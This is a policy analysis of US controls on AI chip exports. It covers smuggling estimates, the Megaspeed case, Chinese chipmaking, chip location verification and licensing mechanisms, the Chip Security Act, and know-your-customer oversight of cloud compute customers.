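The estimates in the table are not fully independent, so they support one another less than they seem to. ChinaTalk, a policy newsletter, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its reseller model from CNAS. For its first method, Epoch AI also assumed that investigators detect around a quarter of smuggling, a figure based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true share is closer to a tenth, far more chips have reached China than this method estimates.

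A newer and even higher estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. SemiAnalysis has not published a count of chips, but Tom's Hardware converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million, using the rated power of the chips alone. Figures from Sastry and colleagues imply that a working cluster needs 1.25 kilowatts for each H100. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range.

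Citing recent court cases, Nvidia puts chip diversion at less than 0.5%, whereas Epoch AI's central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Much of the gap comes from undetected smuggling, which court cases don't include.

By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips made up only about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but about a third of China's. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. The figures for China exclude chips that its companies lawfully rent in foreign data centres. Smuggling has seriously weakened the controls, but China's share would very likely be larger if its companies had been free to buy chips.

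### Megaspeed and the limits of checks after sale

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia inspected its sites and counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 or so, mostly from the Blackwell generation, would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s.

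The gap between the two counts does not prove smuggling, and under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none of the missing chips reached China. Still, an inspection after sale should reveal such a gap, and this one did, but acting on it was harder than finding it.

The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* gives the official account of what followed. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents visited the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about two years after the investigation began.

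The purchases apparently continued after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Decoder reports that a Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of hardware with Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026, eight months after the "no sell" decision. Server assemblers also sell Nvidia's chips, so a customer is not necessarily cut off when Nvidia refuses to sell to it.

BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports that Alibaba, which owns one of the other six companies, denies diverting chips and plans to challenge the decision. Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything covered by US export controls, and The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* notes that BIS will generally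 refuse to grant one. The restriction makes it harder for Megaspeed to expand or replace broken equipment, but it does not recover any chips already missing.

Politics may have contributed to the delay as much as BIS's limited capacity did, and more inspectors would not have helped much if senior officials were reluctant to act on their findings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised the Commerce Department for acting late, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a confrontation with China. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents had spent months on the case before it passed to the Justice Department, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. Commerce maintains that it followed proper procedure.

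The five-country licence requirement moves the first check to before the sale. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 2026) justifies the requirement by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those countries. If it had existed in 2023, Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed approval to sell it chips, and officials could have asked why a new company wanted so many. BIS can add countries, and may have to, because C4ADS traced diverted shipments through India as well as Malaysia. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

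Regulators cannot tell from a licence where a chip is a year later. Congress is considering requiring location tracking, and Nvidia has begun requiring some foreign cloud companies to use tracking software.

### The effect on Chinese chipmaking

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China after the restrictions on the H20. According to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), Huawei now expects its next AI chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that a chip shortage has pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient ways to train and run models, and that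 some now train on Chinese chips.

Futurum's industry analysis *Escape Velocity* goes further, arguing that if controls work only for a limited time and also speed up the development of substitutes, each year of restrictions brings closer the point when they stop working. The United States would then lose both sales to Chinese AI companies and influence over them, because they would no longer depend on American hardware and software.

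The main reply is that China has been trying hard to replace American chips but is still far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Huawei's 2026 production is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, the share is only 6%.

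Some of that production relies on foreign parts. Epoch AI expects about 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips to use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and another 80,000 to use newly smuggled memory. It expects only about 240,000 to have Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the other 750,000 to use a slower type. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, also lacks the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI does not expect it to advance beyond 5-nanometre-class production this decade.

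The controls on memory and equipment target these bottlenecks. A shortage of Nvidia chips gives Huawei more customers and more government support, but neither is enough if it cannot get the memory. Meanwhile, the shortage hurts Chinese AI companies. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's next model was late because the company used Huawei chips.

China's response to the H200 policy also casts doubt on the idea that more American sales would keep it dependent on American chips. When Washington offered better chips, Beijing limited purchases and continued to support its own manufacturers. Tang and Tran conclude that the offer did not appear to alter China's drive for self-sufficiency. Huawei's founder has spoken of a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future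 of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Companies that have already invested in that goal have little reason to abandon it if licences become easier to get.

Huang is probably right that the controls have made China more determined to make its own chips, but China still cannot make enough of them. That could change after 2030, because Chinese memory production is growing quickly and Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to compensate for its older chipmaking machines. Epoch AI expects the first AI chip made this way in 2030, two years after Nvidia's equivalent.

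## Building controls into the chips

An export licence specifies where a chip may go, but it cannot prevent the chip from being moved later. A hardware-enabled mechanism, which could give the seller or a government some control after delivery, is a feature of the chip or its firmware (the built-in software that operates it) that reports or limits where the chip runs or what it does. As of late 2026, Nvidia offers buyers location reporting, but licences that expire and chips that can produce evidence of what they have computed are still proposals.

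### Locating a chip by timing its replies

The best-developed idea relies on the speed of light. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a network of "landmark" servers at known addresses that would exchange signals with each chip:

1. The manufacturer gives every chip its own secret key, which the chip uses to sign messages.
2. A landmark server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
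3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. The number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier reply is useless.

The reply time then limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delays.

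If that server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but not in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is nearly 2,000 km away. Ruling out China from a server in Hanoi would be harder, because the border is only about 140 km away and a reply would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds. Using several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must be inside the circle around each one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also considers timing signals through satellites, though chip owners would probably have to put up antennas.

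GPS would be far more precise, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, recommends timing because a GPS position is easier to fake. Delaying a reply only makes a chip look further away. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia, a smuggler has to make the reply arrive sooner. A private high-speed line might do this if the regulator had assumed the slower speeds of the public internet. Even the speed of signals in fibre is not a strict limit, since radio signals travel about 50% faster, so a cautious regulator would take a 10-millisecond reply to mean that the chip could be up to 1,500 km away.

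The smuggler could also leave a decoy in Malaysia that holds the chip's key and responds in its place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access could extract the key using a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. They propose identifying each chip by its tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes different parts of the chip update a shared counter at the same time, and the order in which the updates arrive differs from chip to chip. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better of two runs identified it every time.

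That test was small, and a smuggler could defeat the method by speeding up the computation. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so if the smuggler could make it 1% faster, for example by overclocking the chip, the 29 milliseconds saved would hide an extra 2,900 km of distance.

Even a perfect location check cannot show who is using a chip. A processor in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out. A Malaysian cloud provider could pass every location check while renting all its chips to a Chinese company.

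The checks also begin only when somebody installs the chip and connects it to a network. A chip that does not reply may be in China, but it may also be broken or still in a warehouse.

Engineers have tried a rudimentary version of timed verification on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald think a full system could be ready in about a year. They estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, is more cautious. It concludes that timed checks, backed by physical inspections, are the most feasible way to track chips and would probably generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that the method has significant shortcomings, which policymakers have given too little attention.

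### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already offers a simpler form of tracking through Fleet Intelligence, a free service that has been generally available since May 2026. According to Nvidia (2026), customers install a small open-source program on their servers, and the program sends data about the chips' temperature, power and use to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia has also developed a way to estimate the chips' location from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

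When Nvidia introduced its monitoring software in 2025, customers could choose whether to use it, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, considered it unlikely to do much about smuggling. Nvidia later required Southeast Asian cloud companies to use it if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the company will also continue to inspect customers' sites. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not given a timetable or explained how it will verify locations during audits.

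The software monitors just over 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The new requirement will raise that number, but it does not cover a shell company that buys servers without claiming to be a cloud provider.

If Megaspeed had been running Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia could have noticed much earlier that about 50,000 chips were missing from its count, because those chips would never have sent it any data. Nvidia and the Commerce Department would still have had to act on that information.

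### Licences that expire

A renewable usage licence would control a chip as well as monitor it. The chip would leave the factory with permission to perform a certain number of operations, or to run until a certain date. After that it would slow down or stop until its owner loaded a new licence signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. This would give the issuer some of the control that a cloud provider has over a rented chip. The chip could check the signature without an internet connection, so even a smuggled chip in an offline data centre would eventually need a new licence.

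An H100 running at 40% utilisation performs about 10^21 operations in 30 days. If each licence covered that amount, a developer would need about 97,500 of them to train a model with 10^26 operations. The issuer would therefore have early warning of a very large training run, if it could tell that the applications came from one developer. It would also need to know whether the developer was training a new model or running existing ones, because both would use up licences.

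The scheme would fail if owners could reset the counter or reinstall old firmware that did not enforce the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that some AI chips, such as the H100, appear to have protection against old firmware, but that this protection is probably not secure enough and new chips may be necessary. It also discusses a more ambitious design called FlexHEG, in which a secure processor would enforce rules on the chip. If regulators could trust that processor to resist tampering, they would have little need to know where the chip was.

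Manufacturers would have to design such features into future chips. Nvidia's current software can show that a chip is in a forbidden country, but it cannot switch the chip off.

### Chips that vouch for their work

Modern AI chips can already produce signed reports about themselves, a process called attestation. Fleet Intelligence uses attestation on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations to confirm that chips are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration.

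Verifying what work a chip has done is much harder than verifying its location. A chip could, for example, sign a count of its operations and a short digest of the model at regular intervals during training. An inspector could later ask the developer for its training records, recompute a few steps and check whether the results match the digests. A regulator would learn much more from this than from a location check, and would not have to rely on what a cloud provider can see of its customers' work.

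In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed as open questions whether a chip's secure area could reliably attest to the data it was processing, how to make such checks efficient enough for large clusters, and how to prevent governments from using the checks for broad surveillance. Nvidia's attestation covers the condition of the chip, not the computation, so it does not answer these questions.

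### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for AI chips that leave the United States. The original Senate text, introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

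Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him they could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They did not put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records. The text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed for the House defence bill that June gives Commerce a year to act and allows several kinds of "chip security mechanism", including:

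- periodic audits at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements from an American-headquartered company, or another entity that Commerce trusts, that it can account for all the chips;
- timed location checks using landmark servers.

Commerce could therefore comply without requiring any new feature on a chip. The law also does not tell it to require physical changes to hardware, a kill switch or "geofencing", which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. A usage licence that disabled a chip would go well beyond what the law requires. Commerce could require stronger mechanisms later, but Rehman (2026) calculates in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that these might not arrive until about four years after the law passes.

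Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be a surprise, so a company could prepare for them. The Supermicro prosecution somewhat supports this concern. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers, with serial-number stickers, after shipping the real ones to China. A timed challenge would have exposed the replicas, because they had no working chips to sign it.

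The bill is now close to becoming law. The Senate had already included it in its version of the annual defence bill, and on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last congressional leader to approve its inclusion in the final package. Eastland reports that the three chip bills in the package had changed little, but Congress still had to release the final text and vote on it. The White House has signalled support for some of the chip measures, including tracking, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce*.

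### Security, trust and the chips already sold

Any feature that lets an outsider communicate with a chip could also help an attacker. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that American companies and government agencies use the same chips as foreign buyers. A hacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate sensitive systems or even disable them. This risk is much greater for a chip that can be remotely disabled than for one that only answers timed challenges. Huizenga's text exempts chips in the United States, but the exemption would not help much if manufacturers put the same firmware on every chip.

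Tampering is a more immediate problem, although it may be expensive at scale. Every chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys to build decoys for all of them. It could be easier to take over a landmark server and falsify the timings. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Avellar and Grunewald would have the manufacturers run them. CSET's arrangement seems safer, since a manufacturer could lose a large customer by reporting what it finds.

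Foreign buyers may not want chips that report to an American company. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. Buyers might accept them in return for easier access to chips, and Huizenga's text calls for Commerce to consider looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Nvidia's software if it helped those customers get approval, but he worried that the new export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

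These controls do little about the chips already smuggled into China, which Epoch AI's central estimate puts at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s. Manufacturers could add timed checks to some older chips through a firmware update, but nobody with smuggled chips has a reason to install it.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a low-tech alternative, which would first require a registry of who owns which chip. Officials would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner who had secretly resold the chips could not produce them, so the checks could expose old diversions as well as new ones. Data centres already replace faulty chips, about 0.45% a year in one American study, so removing a few more would cause little disruption.

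China's government has repeatedly denounced the three chip bills as an attempt to weaponise trade and technology, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Tracking could give Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, but Nvidia has less to lose in China than before. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although Eastland reports that it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Nvidia would lose more if distrust spread to buyers in countries where it can still sell its best chips.

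## Supervising the customers of cloud providers

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Singapore, but not who is using it. The company that rents out the chip can cut off the customer's access, and it is better placed to find out who is using the chip because it signs the contract and sends the bills. Most proposals for the cloud stage therefore try to use information that providers already have.

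### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues compare compute providers to airlines, which have to keep records on passengers, check their identities and refuse to let some of them board. They propose that providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

*Securing* means preventing the theft of models and data from the provider's machines. Providers already have locks, guards and firewalls, which Heim and colleagues consider adequate against opportunistic attackers but not against hackers backed by a government. *Record keeping* means storing information on who rented which chips and for how long. Providers already need this information for billing, and investigators could use it to trace the developer of a model that caused harm.

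*Verification* takes more effort, because the provider has to check customers' identities and whether they are doing the work they declared. *Enforcement* means limiting or ending a customer's access. A provider can easily close an account, but it usually cannot block a particular model, because it does not see which models its customers are running.

### How a know-your-customer scheme would work

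Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, set out the identity checks in detail, borrowing from the rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese software company asks an American provider for 32,500 H100s for 90 days, enough for about 10^26 operations. The scheme would work roughly like this:

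1. The provider estimates whether the customer could cross a set threshold of operations. An order this large would go through the sales team, so the provider would know in advance. For a customer whose use grows gradually, it would keep a running count, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
2. The customer supplies proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of its directors, and identifies anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider checks these details against government registries.
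3. The customer explains in general terms what it wants the chips for. If it plans to rent them on to somebody else, the provider may investigate that company too.
4. While the contract runs, the provider looks for changes, such as signs of training from a customer that had said it would only run existing models.
5. The provider reports customers that fit a "high-risk" profile to the government. Warning signs include a place on a sanctions list, strong links to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.
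6. If a customer reaches the threshold without completing the checks, the provider cuts it off. The government could also order a provider to suspend a customer that had broken the rules.

The provider would probably report the subsidiary because its parent is Chinese, but would not necessarily refuse to serve it. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they feared that American providers would lose business and that China would be encouraged to build up its own computing capacity. They wanted to require a licence only for companies on the Entity List that rent above the threshold. Know-your-customer checks give the government information, but it still needs a separate rule on which customers providers must turn away.

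The timing of the warnings depends on whether the provider can measure utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the subsidiary would reach half of 10^26 operations on day 45. A provider that could not measure utilisation, and cautiously assumed the chips were running at full speed, would issue the warning for that level on day 18.

Banking also shows that a duty to report achieves little without enforcement. Egan and Heim write that American regulators did not enforce reporting under the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

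### What a provider can see without reading code

Cloud contracts generally prevent providers from looking at a customer's code or data. Providers can still learn a good deal from other sources, which Heim and colleagues identified from privacy policies and from interviews with six providers.

| Information | What it helps to show | Do providers already collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes, but customers can fake much of it |
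| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most the customer could have computed | Yes, and it is very hard to fake |
| Power use and network traffic in the cluster | Whether chips are working together, and on what kind of job | Yes |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Whether the job looks like training | Some do |
| Code, data and model settings | What the customer is building | No |

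Billing records are enough to estimate how many operations each customer has used, which Heim and colleagues call "compute accounting". For 10,000 H100s over 90 days, the estimate is about 3.1 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, or 7.7 × 10^25 at 100%. Readings from the chips themselves would narrow the range.

This total is an upper limit for any one model, because customers also use compute for experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total use could be two to four times what the final training run needs. The customer with 10,000 H100s might therefore have trained a model with about 0.8 to 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The EU's threshold of 10^25 falls within that range, so the provider would have to ask the customer whether the model exceeded it.

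It would also need to know whether the customer was training a model. In training, the computer runs data through the model, calculates how to change the model's internal values, and updates them. Running a finished model involves only the first step. Heim and colleagues expect a very large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the outside world. A chatbot, by contrast, must continually exchange messages with its users.

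### How well classification works

In 2024, Heim and colleagues reviewed research in which programs could identify AI workloads with about 95% accuracy. They warned that this might not be accurate enough for real data centres, where software and hardware vary more than in a laboratory and a false alarm could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari ran a much harder test for *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. The jobs included training, running finished models, and unrelated work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they took nine standard readings from each chip, including its power use, temperature and memory use. Taking these readings does not slow the chip or reveal the customer's data.

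They then trained a classifier to distinguish training from other workloads. On 30-second samples from runs it had not seen, it was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training samples and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. It was also more than 99% accurate on the ninth chip model after learning from the other eight.

A false-positive rate of 3% can make most alarms false at a large provider, because many of its customers are not training anything. If the provider checked 10,000 samples and 100 of them came from training, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 303, so three out of four alarms would be false. The provider could reduce the problem by checking only customers with very large clusters, as Heim and colleagues suggest, and by watching each job for days rather than seconds. Rahman and Tajdari note that it could also require more certainty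 before raising an alarm, although a regulator looking for secret training might prefer a lower threshold.

They also tested the classifier against customers who try to hide what they are doing, using 20 families of disguise over five rounds and improving the classifier after each. The classifier averaged 92.2% accuracy on kinds of disguise missing from its training data. The hardest disguises were designed with full knowledge of how an earlier version worked, and the improved classifier caught between 43% and 87% of these.

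Disguises spread over several chips were easier to detect, with a success rate of at least 99.6%, because the traffic between chips gave the classifier more information. This is encouraging because developers train leading models on many chips. But the largest systems in the test had eight chips, and it is not yet known whether the result holds for tens of thousands.

The categories may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training a model and running one may become more alike. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers during training, so much of the work is the same as in ordinary use. A provider might then classify a job correctly and still learn little about its risk.

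### What stays hidden

Even a perfect classifier would not show what a model is for, what data it was trained on or whether its developer had tested it for dangerous abilities. Two customers could rent identical clusters for the same length of time, one to train a weather model and the other a model that helps design pathogens. To tell them apart, the provider would have to rely largely on what the customers told it.

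Confidential computing might help. Many new processors, including the H100, have a protected area that keeps code and data secret even from the machine's owner. Combined with attestation, this area could in principle let a customer prove that it had run a particular safety test, or had not used a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues describe several projects working on this, but as of 2024 nobody had fully validated the methods in commercial use.

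The same technology can make supervision harder, because customers can use it to hide their work without proving anything about it. To get the benefits, a government would probably have to require specific proofs from the largest customers.

### The unfinished American rule

The United States has twice ordered checks on foreign cloud customers, but no general requirement has taken effect yet. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. The order targeted hackers, who could rent American servers, use them in an attack and quickly move to other servers. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

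In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the requirements to AI. Providers would also have to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, and foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to check their own customers. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed in January, combined this order with the earlier one. The rule would also have let the department restrict the accounts of foreign hackers, or of customers from a country that many such hackers used. As Heim and colleagues point out, the department could not have stopped a foreign customer from training a model merely because the model might prove dangerous later.

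The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) predicted a final rule by the end of the year. Commerce did not issue one by then. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and with it the instruction to collect reports on AI training. The revocation left his 2021 order on identity checks in place, but providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers in spring 2026, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by a fellow at the think tank CNAS.

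The fellow gives the example of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services. Reuters journalists found this in Chinese procurement documents. The remote-access rule of November 2026 now requires chip suppliers to ask about the customers of foreign data centres, but it does not replace a general identity check at American data centres.

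Other governments have made more progress on monitoring data centres than on monitoring their customers. EU rules described by Heim and colleagues require data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their installed power, energy use and data traffic. At 1.25 kilowatts per H100, a site with only 400 H100s would have to report. But the rules are meant to save energy, and the reports do not identify customers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

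### Objections to the rule

Many companies opposed the 2024 proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure firms, argued that the rule's definition of IaaS lacked a coherent scope and that its "risk-based" standard for identity checks was too vague. It also complained that the rule ignored which companies have access to customer information. ITIF, a technology think tank, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but considered the proposed measures ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024).

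The rule was difficult partly because it tried to deal with both hackers and AI developers. A hacker may need only a cheap server for a few days, so the identity checks had to cover every foreign customer, however small. Some companies had told Commerce in 2021 that skilled hackers would get around such checks anyway. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips is much easier to find, and its provider has good commercial reasons to know who will pay the bill.

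Cost is a related concern. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. They expect a scheme for AI compute to cost far less, because only a few customers of a few large providers would cross the threshold. This is a good argument for their own design, but it doesn't apply to a rule that covers every foreign account.

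The burden on small providers depends on the threshold. A company with 2,000 H100s, running at 40% utilisation, would need four years to supply one customer with 10^26 operations. At the EU's threshold of 10^25, it would need less than five months, and would have to set up a compliance system for perhaps a single customer. The 2024 proposal offered an exemption to providers with approved programmes for preventing abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* examines the idea of a consortium in which providers would share data while protecting privacy. Taking part would count in favour of a company seeking the exemption.

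The CNAS fellow responds to fears of surveillance by arguing that providers would report who their customers are, not what is in their files, much as banks already do. This is persuasive for a basic identity check, but records of computing use can be sensitive too, since they could reveal when a company is training its next model and how large it will be. Foreign customers may also object to an American company sending such records to the US government. Heim and colleagues suggest that for customers in allied countries, providers could report to the customer's own government, which would share some information with the United States.

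Customers who dislike the checks could also switch to other providers. CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* warns that the proposed rule would not reach providers outside American jurisdiction, and recommends working with allies on common requirements. Egan and Heim's narrower scheme has the same problem. They thought the United States could use its control over chip exports to win other countries' support, but preferred to start with diplomacy.

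### Split orders and resellers

Bank customers have long avoided reports on transactions above $10,000 by breaking them into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. A cloud customer could similarly divide a 10^26-operation job equally among three providers. Each would count about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and none would issue even the 50% warning.

Moving a half-trained model from one provider to the next is relatively easy to detect. Each provider would see only part of the total compute, but it would also see the customer using an unusually large cluster. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording how fast customers use compute as well as how much they use in total.

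Training a model on several providers' chips at once is harder to detect because each cluster is smaller. It used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that newer methods need far less communication. The machines that trained one model, INTELLECT-1, over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The paper concludes that splitting training this way has become significantly more feasible, but that the likelihood of anyone trying it is uncertain.

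Providers could catch more of these customers by comparing records. American competition law may limit what rivals can share, but Egan and Heim note that the authorities have accepted similar exchanges about cybersecurity threats. They also suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. This would miss a customer who used a different shell company for each order, unless the providers also compared the ultimate owners. Providers would also have to recognise training on their own machines, so any weakness in their classifiers would affect the comparison.

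When a reseller rents chips from a cloud provider and then rents them to others, the provider may know only the reseller. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024) notes that foreign resellers generally do not keep track of their customers' identities. The proposed rule would have required American providers to make their foreign resellers do so. Without such a requirement, a provider has to negotiate for the information. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that existing contracts may not give companies enough information about their customers' customers.

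### Developers that own their data centres

A provider can supervise a developer only if they are separate companies. Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, rents some of it out but trains its own models on its own chips. Meta rents out none. Five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and all except Oracle develop their own large models. Epoch AI's ownership estimates do not show how much compute each company keeps for itself, so the share without an outside supervisor is uncertain but clearly large.

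A rule that covered only rented computing would apply to most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's work but miss much of the work of Google and Meta, which own data centers, even if the models were equally capable. Heim and colleagues would close this gap by also counting companies that use their own data centers as compute providers, but each company would then report on itself.

Even when a cloud provider and its customer are separate companies, they may not be independent of each other. Microsoft has a financial stake in OpenAI's success, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic's, and Heim and colleagues worry that such partners could collude on false reports. Other providers compete with their customers. Anthropic uses Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its rival SpaceXAI, so a strict record-keeping duty could give SpaceXAI detailed information about Anthropic's work.

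Executive Order 14110 dealt with part of this by requiring owners to report large clusters directly to the government, whether or not they rented them out. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A developer could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days with a third as many chips, so a company could have trained a reportable model on a cluster that it did not have to report. The reporting requirement ended with the order. Heim and colleagues also suggest spot checks, a whistleblower scheme and perhaps licences for the providers themselves.

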